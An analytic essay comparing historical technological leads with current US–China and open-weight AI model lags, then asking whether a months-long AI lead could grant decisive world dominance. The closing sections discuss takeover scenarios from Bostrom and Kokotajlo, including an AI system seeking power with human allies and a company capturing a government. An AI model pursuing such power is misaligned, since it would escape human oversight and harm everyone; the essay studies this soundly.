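Bostrom also argues that gaps have narrowed over the long run. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. But a trend over millennia is weak evidence about the past eighty years. In the first table, all eight leads that began before 1971 ended within about five years, while the two that began later lasted about ten years or more.

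The number of serious competitors also affects how long a lead lasts. Bostrom illustrates this by assuming that projects' finishing times follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is two years, the expected gap between the first and second to finish is 27 months with two projects, 13 months with ten and about 9 months with a hundred. He thinks there are usually only a handful of serious competitors for any one strategic technology.

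### How other lists choose their cases

Brow considered only technologies from the Second World War onwards in which a government had invested heavily to gain an advantage over an adversary. That rule would exclude SpaceX's rockets. From the technologies that qualified, he chose radar partly because Britain's success was surprising, and stealth "primarily due to its longevity as an advantage", so the stealth case can't show how long leads usually last.

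The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) used much stricter rules to choose cases for *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control that did not measure lags. They included every weapon or weapon platform that states have used since about 1760, in 24 categories. They left out components, means of production, and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as stealth. They also checked the effect of these exclusions and found that a longer list would have made their theory look stronger.

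Their rules would remove stealth and probably jet engines from the first table. The median would still be 39 months, but the longest lag would fall from 34 years to 10.

### What ten cases can support

Even if the ten cases were a random sample of technological leads, they would only place the true median lag somewhere between 10 and 119 months, the second-shortest and second-longest lags, with about 98% confidence. Each case would have an even chance of being longer or shorter than the true median, so the chance of nine or ten falling on the same side would be 22 in 1,024.

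The sample is also effectively smaller than ten, because seven of the cases are races between the United States and the Soviet Union. Anything peculiar to that rivalry, such as Stalin's willingness to accept any sacrifice, affects several of the lags. The Soviet leads in missiles, satellites and human spaceflight all depended on versions of the same rocket, the R-7. Counting the seven as one case, with a lag equal to their median of 37 months, leaves four cases with a median of 78 months.

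Lists of famous races also lean towards short lags, because a technology that one country held alone for decades rarely gets called a race. Some of the best-remembered races were partly imaginary. In the late 1950s, for example, Americans raced to close a missile gap that did not exist. According to the timeline in *Are you really in a race?*, by 7 November 1957, five weeks after Sputnik 1, an official report was claiming that there was a gap. Such fears may have shortened the American lags by loosening budgets.

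Secret leads are missing for a different reason. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978 without knowing that anyone was ahead of them, so nobody could have listed that lead at the time.

Leaders also share many technologies voluntarily. In a contribution to Katja Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread across the world because a small group gains more by selling or leasing its invention than by keeping it to itself. Such technologies can spread quickly but seldom appear in lists of strategic races.

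Adding two leads that have not yet ended to the ten completed cases raises the median from 39 months to 45, because both have already lasted longer than that. No rival has yet fielded a stealth bomber, after more than 32 years, or made chips commercially with its own extreme ultraviolet machines, after more than eight.

The table also doesn't account for rivals that chose not to copy. After the Second World War, most naval powers considered the cost of fighting with aircraft carriers and stopped competing, allied with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, according to Albert Chavez's review of Michael Horowitz's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. The number of years until a second navy matched the American carrier fleet would reflect those choices more than the difficulty of building a carrier.

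### Horowitz's theory of cost and organisation

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory tries to explain these choices with two factors. Financial intensity is the amount of money and other resources a state needs to adopt an innovation. Organisational capital is what it needs in order to change how its forces recruit, train and operate. The more of both an innovation requires, the fewer states adopt it and the more look for alternatives.

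Carrier warfare requires both a lot of money and extensive reorganisation. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, so at first mostly rich states acquired them, which widened the gap between those states and everyone else. Horowitz expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. A state can also pay for a bomb gradually, whereas part of a carrier is of little use to a navy.

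Reorganising can be harder for an established power than for a newcomer. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, Germany had no large, outdated fleet to abandon, which eventually helped it gain on Britain. Horowitz finds the same pattern in suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to change its methods. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had succeeded with older methods, did not.

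Gilli and Gilli dispute that last case in *The spread of military innovations*, arguing that it does not support the theory once they correct problems in Horowitz's research design. They give more weight to tactical incentives, meaning a group's need to overcome an enemy with better technology. Horowitz responded, and they replied in *Authors' Response* (2015).

### What sorts short leads from long ones

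The next table rates the cases on Horowitz's two factors and two others, leaks and the rival's earlier work. The ratings are rough, and anyone making them already knows how long each lead lasted, which makes it too easy to find a good fit with the factors.

| Technology | Lag in months | Rival's work before the leader succeeded | Cost to the rival | Change to the rival's organisation | Leaks to the rival |
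|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 4 | 26 months | Low | Little | None known |
| Crewed spacecraft | 10 | Under way, length unclear | High | Little | None known |
| Intercontinental missile | 15 | 79 months | High | Some | None known |
| Jet aircraft | 21 | 28 months | Low | Little | None known |
| Hydrogen bomb | 37 | 32 months | High | Little | Some, of doubtful use |
| Nuclear-powered submarine | 41 | 28 months | High | Some | None known |
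| Atomic bomb | 49 | A small project | Very high | Little | Many |
| MIRV | About 60 | Unclear | Unclear | Little | Unclear |
| Reusable booster | 119 | None on an orbital booster that could land | Moderate | Much | Landings broadcast live |
| Stealth aircraft | About 400 | None, and China began about 14 years later | High | Much | Many |

Cost is a poor predictor of how long rivals took to catch up in these cases. The Soviet atomic project involved more than 600,000 people and caught up in 49 months. Elon Musk put the cost of developing reusable boosters at about $1 billion, yet his rivals took 119 months to catch up. Cost predicts these times poorly partly because every follower in the table could afford the technology. It better explains why Britain, France and China tested atomic bombs 7 to 19 years after the United States. Horowitz designed his theory to explain how widely innovations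 spread, not how soon a second country or company acquires them.

The two longest leads were the ones where rivals had to reorganise to catch up. Soviet doctrine had relied on air defence for decades, and the established launch companies had factories and new rockets designed for single-use boosters. But the Soviet Union still took about five years to deploy MIRVs, which required little reorganisation because they went onto missiles that both it and the United States already knew how to operate.

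Complexity, which Gilli and Gilli blame for China's slow progress on stealth, is a poor predictor of how long rivals took to catch up in the other cases. A nuclear submarine is enormously complicated, but the Soviet Union trailed the United States by less time in getting one under way than in building an atomic bomb.

In these cases, leaks were associated with longer leads, the opposite of what one would expect. China had stolen designs and the wreckage of an F-117, and the whole world could watch SpaceX land its rockets, yet stealth aircraft and reusable rockets were the two longest leads. Some of this may be reverse causation, because a long lead gives spies more time to steal.

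Weak demand helps explain the same two leads. The Soviet Union expected to defend its airspace against bombers, and most launch companies flew too few rockets to recover the cost of reuse. This fits Gilli and Gilli's emphasis on incentives better than Horowitz's on capacity. But demand can't explain why the United States matched Sputnik in 4 months while the Soviet Union took 49 to match the atomic bomb, since both governments badly wanted to catch up once they fell behind.

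The short leads differ from the long ones most clearly in how much work the rival had already done. In the six shortest leads, the rival already had a substantial programme when the leader succeeded. In the other four, the rival's programme was small, nonexistent or hard to date.

The total time a follower needed is the lag plus the time it had already spent working when the leader succeeded. For the six followers with a usable starting date, including the Soviet atomic project from its August 1945 decree, the totals run from 30 months for the American satellite to 94 for the American missile. Blue Origin took about 110 months from announcing New Glenn to landing it, and China took about 240 to field the J-20. The median of all eight totals is about 70 months, while the median lag for the same technologies is 39. A rival that starts only when it sees the leader succeed should therefore expect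 to need almost six years.

Even that may be too short, because the British jet total starts with Frank Whittle's first engine run and the American satellite total starts after the Army already had a suitable missile. But some followers might have worked faster if they had known from the start that the technology was possible.

The explanation is partly arithmetic, since a project that starts earlier will usually finish earlier. Among the six shortest leads, more earlier work by the rival also didn't always mean a shorter lead. The Americans had worked on an intercontinental missile for 79 months before the R-7 flew and on a satellite for only 26 months before Sputnik, but they matched the satellite sooner. A leader also may not know how much progress its rivals have made, as the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb showed.

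Whether a rival already has a programme is a particularly poor guide to how soon it will reach parity. The Soviet Union was already building nuclear submarines when the quiet USS *Thresher* entered service, but it took about 17 years to start quieting its own by mounting machinery on rafts. China had worked on jet engines for decades before it matched the thrust of the F-22's engines. The complexity of these technologies and the tacit knowledge they require explain the delays better.

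The dates make it hard to separate the causes further. Both of the longest leads began after 1980, when weapons had grown more complex, and lasted through years when the United States had no military rival of equal strength. SpaceX's competitors were companies with shareholders or budgets to consider, not superpowers that felt threatened. China's prototype extreme ultraviolet machine came about 19 years after ASML's, which is also a long lag, but the technology is very complex, and China faced export controls and started late.

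## How long do leads in frontier AI last now?

Leads in frontier AI are much shorter than the historical ones, whose median was 39 months. Among the top American companies, a new model usually holds the highest score for a few weeks. The best Chinese models of 2026 scored about as well as American ones had two to eight months earlier, depending on the tests and how the gap is counted. Outsiders can measure only the models that companies release, so the real leads may be longer.

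### From a score to a number of months

Researchers compare AI models by giving them the same standard tests, called benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, each combine many benchmarks into one score. To measure a follower's lag, researchers look up when any model first reached the follower's score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leaders. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, then scored 368, which was 31 points higher.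 A new record like this immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the time lag, which is counted from the date the leader passed 337.

Percentage gaps are the least useful measure, because many of these scales have no natural zero. Epoch fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink each percentage gap to almost nothing without any change in the models.

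The length of a lag also depends on which leading model researchers count from. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. The lag is 256 days counting from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 beat, and 153 days counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher.

Epoch uses the shorter count and makes a further allowance for followers. Because its scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats an older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. On this rule open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026, which is generous to them. The average would be six months if Epoch required the follower's best-estimate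 score to be higher. Epoch also puts the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### Weeks between companies

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch's index for about a year. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. For example, Google took the lead on 18 November 2025 and OpenAI on 11 December. Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-setting models on 5 February 2026. Google retook the lead two weeks later, and OpenAI two weeks after that.

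Many of these changes are too small to mean much. When GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro in December, the margin was 0.3 points, while Epoch's uncertainty range for each score was about ten points wide. Seven weeks is also too short for a rival to build a response to a new model. As with the American and Soviet missile programmes, the companies were working at the same time, and the gaps mostly reflect who finished first.

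### Months between countries

Every model that held the record on Epoch AI's measure between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch counts scores within one point of each other as equal in this comparison.

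Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while nearly all the leading American ones are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's own service. A lag between open and closed models is therefore largely a lag between China and the United States. Yet over almost the same period, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were only three months behind on average. American open-weight models probably account for some of the difference. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was only 71 days behind when it came out, by Raschka's count.

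In its own tests, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared models on hacking tasks. It found that the best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result for Z.ai's next model, and one for a test in which models interpret photographs of furniture assembly.

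| What researchers compared | Source and period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Chinese and American models, five subjects | CAISI, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
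| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | UK AISI, open-weight models of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | UK AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

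These figures show no clear trend. The open-weight lag on general benchmarks has stayed between three and four months. The lag on hacking appears to have risen from 4–7 months to 6–7, but the two sources use different tests, so the rise may not be real.

### Three per cent or nine months?

In the autumn of 2026, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put Chinese AI 3% behind American AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure compares the scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the best Anthropic model on a single benchmark, LiveBench. The same analyst had put the gap at 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, but only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. That autumn, a technology site warned that Chinese AI might fall nine months behind.

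*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It suggests that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stop Chinese ones from training on their models' answers, and also cites tighter export controls on chips.

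The choice of benchmark alone can produce very different gaps between the same two models.

| Measure | Best Chinese score | Best American score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, early October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | Anthropic's best, 83.4 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | 8% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, late November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 28% |

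Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 8% on one Artificial Analysis index and by 28% on another. Shortly before the November figure, Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. The new ones include a measure of how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on them. Raschka used the Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time.

Rankings based on people's preferences have a similar problem. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports a 2.7% gap on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. In March 2026, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

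### Tests that everyone passes

A benchmark stops separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right, so it can make a lead look shorter than it is. CAISI's results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put it about two months behind. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three benchmarks below.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
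|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

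To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, assumes that the chance of success depends only on *θ* − *δ*, and finds the values that best fit the results. On its scale, a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. It should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. An easy test may not show this difference, because both models pass it.

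Developers can also train for public benchmarks, and Epoch finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. But whether a test is private can't fully explain the size of the gap, because the widest gap of all was on CAISI's hacking test, which used challenges from a public website. The type of task also seems to matter. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack, although it had fewer results for long attacks.

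In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a comparison of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests on 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the strongest American models did so on 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public cannot do.

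CAISI finds that the gap between the US and China is widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it roughly steady. CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to show a widening gap.

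### Models that the public has not seen

Companies often have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. No Chinese model had passed o3 on Epoch's index by December 2025, but Kimi K2.5 did on 27 January 2026. That is a lag of 286 days from o3's release and 403 days from its announcement. The longer figure may overstate the lag, because OpenAI changed the model before releasing it.

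Followers may also hold models back, but Chinese companies usually publish their best ones. Measured lags therefore probably understate the American lead when unreleased models are counted, though they are a fair guide to the gap between models customers can use. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking within two months, as American companies released newer models.

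### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and the full version that December. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. It also said o1 improved with more of this training and more time to think. On an American mathematics olympiad qualifying exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. But OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded the model, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but not the details of the training.

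DeepSeek was well placed to use that hint. In February 2024 it had published a reinforcement learning method for teaching models mathematics, and by December it had a strong general model, DeepSeek-V3, to apply the method to. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI's, and the Chinese company Alibaba followed with its own eight days later.

According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, engineers gave the untuned version of V3 problems that a program could check, such as mathematics with one right answer and code that had to pass tests. They rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout but supplied no examples of good reasoning. During training, the score on the olympiad qualifying exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and the chains of reasoning grew longer without the engineers asking for it. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that mixed languages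 and was hard to read. For R1, the engineers first trained V3 on a few thousand worked solutions, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on a larger set of examples, mostly from their own models.

DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods, grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, but gave up on both. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one of them. It wasn't clear from o1's demonstration which method to use, but each attempt took few enough resources that DeepSeek could try several within months.

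DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1 and 46 days after it released the full version. R1 scored 79.8% on the olympiad qualifying exam and o1 scored 79.2%. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the American investor Marc Andreessen called this AI's Sputnik moment. R1 was more like Explorer 1, the satellite the United States launched 119 days after Sputnik, because both were the follower's answer. The United States also had most of the necessary hardware when the Soviet Union overtook it.

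### How followers catch up

**Publications.** DeepSeek published R1's method and weights, and university researchers reproduced the main effect on much smaller models within weeks. American companies publish less, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese researchers can still read those companies' blog posts and adopt techniques the companies have shown to work. Nobody has measured how many months rivals save by using published work.

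**Staff moves.** Meta's experience suggests that hiring from rivals can help a company catch up. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, its best version was about 11 points behind the leader on Epoch's index. Meta then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, and a year later its new model, Muse Spark, was under 3 points behind. Meta also had enormous computing power, so the new staff don't account for all of the gain. The evidence for China is thinner. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there and that more of them now stay, which helps Chinese companies but doesn't bring them other companies' secrets.

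**Distillation** means sending a stronger model many questions and training another model on the answers. This gives a follower examples of good work that would otherwise be expensive to produce. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, including the FBI, said that Chinese developers had aggressively distilled American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation in the case of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek replied that V3's training data ended in July 2024, before any reasoning model was public, but acknowledged that the web pages in it included text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's o1 hid its raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that reasoning.

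The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much time distillation saves. According to Heffernan, it reasons that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, which alone should give it a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about six and a half months, so the institute concludes that distillation cuts the lead roughly in half. The estimate is weakest in its 13-month figure, which nobody can observe. ChinaTalk gives nearly the same figures, 6–7 months and 13–14, but attributes the difference to everything a close follower can borrow, including proven methods, stolen secrets and training material. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream.

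Distillation may also help explain why Chinese models do worse at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a follower can collect fewer useful answers to train on. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, but it is too early to see their effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only weeks later. It was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in July.

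A follower can match a leader's old score with far less computing than the leader used. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, while DeepSeek used about a fifth as many, 4.0 × 10²⁴, to train R1, which scored 13 points higher. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the computing, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. These numbers leave out failed experiments, as does the $6 million that DeepSeek said it had spent on training. Lower training costs also eventually bring frontier performance to ordinary users. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

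## What do the past cases imply for a future AI lead?

A project that builds a much more powerful AI system will probably be months ahead of its nearest rival, not years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a lead that short could be enough to take over the world if AI progress became very fast. If progress sped up tenfold, a seven-month lead would equal at most about six years of progress at the old speed, unless rivals did not speed up at all.

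### When a few months could be decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination," according to a reader quoting him on KatjaGrace's reading-group page. Whether a short lead could bring such an advantage depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, a leader a few months ahead will finish before its rival begins, but if it takes decades, several projects will go through it together.

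In the same reading group, Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. If a team with a budget of $1 billion became 1,000 times as productive, it would have the equivalent of a $1 trillion budget, less than the world spends on its militaries. Even if it became 10,000 times as productive, it would have only a modest share of world output.

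Budgets have grown since he wrote that in 2014. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues say in *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, that leading American companies were spending several hundred billion dollars on AI computing infrastructure in 2025. A $100 billion project would need to become only 100 times as productive to match Christiano's larger example.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even without a sudden leap. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, in which many projects improve steadily and learn from each other.

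He started from the claim that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He used chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 90% of the time, and thought the strongest country would sometimes have had at least that advantage. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter aircraft could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

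Thirty years of progress would take 3 years at 10 times the speed, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, at 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough if progress speeds up this much.

He used a simple model to explain how a project could build such a lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and everyone can use the published ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, the leading project hoards 10, and its nearest rival hoards 8. After five years the leader can use 550 discoveries and the rival 540, and the gap grows by two a year. The gap would grow faster if having more discoveries also sped up a project's research.

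The leader also has to keep its secrets and survive without selling them. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. He thought investors or governments would support an unprofitable project for years, as DeepMind's parent company was then doing. He put the chance that a single project or AI system would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

His estimate for a lead that has shrunk to six months is too high. He said it would equal 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, it would equal 5 to 50 years. It would equal 30 years only if progress is 60 times as fast.

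### Would a 30-year lead be enough?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of how much a technological lead can matter in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. An American-led coalition with roughly equal numbers and a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated it in a 100-hour ground war.

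The war is good evidence that such a lead wins battles, but weaker evidence that it would let a country dominate the world, because the coalition did not try to occupy Iraq and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States also led in stealth aircraft for 34 years without dominating Russia or China, though that was a lead in only one technology, and Kokotajlo imagined being 30 years ahead in everything.

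Members of KatjaGrace's reading group discussed an older example, the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards. The Spaniards also recruited many local allies and brought diseases that killed their opponents. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system seeking power could find human allies too.

### The mistake in the argument

Christiano objected that a leading project would need chips, energy, data and software from the rest of the economy. A project that hoarded its inventions would earn less than one that sold them, and would soon have less computing power. To have more than everyone else combined, it would need a large share of the world's spending, so it would look more like a coalition of states than a company. He accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily.

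A company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do this with closed models, but rivals can still learn from the models' answers through distillation.

Kokotajlo later found another mistake and withdrew his original argument. He had confused a lead counted in discoveries with a lead counted in time. A rival that is 50 discoveries behind and gains 100 a year needs six months to catch up. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 a year and needs 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need to hoard ten times as many discoveries.

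He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind, representing research that everyone can use, pushes both cars forward at once, the time gap shrinks.

Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that such leads were common. But he now thought a project would struggle to keep its lead while progress sped up, unless it did a large share of the research. He suggested that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably be enough. He imagined a company taking over a government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it.

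### Seven months at ten times the speed

American AI models led Chinese ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. If AI then made the leader's research ten times as fast, the value of a seven-month lead would depend on whether the follower's research sped up too.

| What happens to the follower | Time it needs to catch up | Value of the lead in progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
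| It speeds up tenfold, seven months after the leader | 7 months | 70 months |
| It speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| It does not speed up, and a year passes | 115 months | 115 months |

The follower would speed up later than the leader if it had to build each generation of AI researchers itself, but at the same time if the gains came from methods or models that both could use.

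None of these leads comes close to 30 years. If a follower stayed seven months behind, the gap would equal 30 years of progress at the old speed only if progress became more than 50 times as fast. If the leader alone sped up tenfold, it would need more than three years to get that far ahead. A 39-month lead, the median in the historical cases, would equal more than 32 years of progress at the old speed if progress became ten times as fast.

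### Is AI research already speeding up?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than activity. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. The agents also did very little of the high-level planning. Computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run, and OpenAI thinks it may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

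Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.

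They also roughly estimated that, for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models improved by 16 points. If that made researchers four times as productive, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Reaching 15% per point would have required a ninefold gain.

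Cunningham and colleagues say that they have almost no direct evidence for how much a point is worth and that the figure is probably rising. AI can still speed up research below the threshold, but the speed-up would fade unless companies kept adding people and chips.

Forecasters consider even a threefold acceleration unlikely, let alone a tenfold one. In an August 2025 survey by the research organisation METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

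### Would followers speed up too?

Followers can use AI researchers too. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones, so a follower would probably start speeding up soon after the leader. This makes the three-week lag more plausible, at least for a rival that mainly needs better software.

Chips could instead prolong a lead. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company with 16 times as much computing power could run many more of them. A follower that first had to build chip factories would also speed up less, because faster software research does not speed up construction. But if experiments need a lot of computing power, the leader's research will slow down too. Cunningham and colleagues think that even small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in power if AI began to accelerate its own progress, but they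 do not estimate how large.

The steady open-weight lag does not settle the matter. Epoch AI measured it in years when research sped up far less than tenfold.

### How long does it take to use a lead?

A lead is useful only if it lasts longer than it takes to turn a technical success into usable power. In the past cases, this often took years.

| Technology | First success | First usable form | Conversion time | Lead over first rival |
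|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable booster | Landing, December 2015 | Second flight, March 2017 | 15 months | 119 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | Two-stage test, November 1952 | Test of bombs an aircraft could carry, spring 1954 | About 16 months | 37 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Flight, August 1957 | Missiles on alert, December 1959 | 28 months | 15 months |
| Atomic bomb | Test, July 1945 | Enough bombs to seriously damage the Soviet Union, 1949 or later | At least 4 years | 4 years |
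| Jet aircraft | Flight, August 1939 | Fighters in combat units, summer 1944 | About 5 years | 21 months |
| Stealth aircraft | Flight, December 1977 | F-117 in service, October 1983 | Almost 6 years | About 34 years |

Germany's lead in jets ended before its combat units had jet fighters. Even the shortest conversion time in the table is twice as long as a seven-month AI lead.

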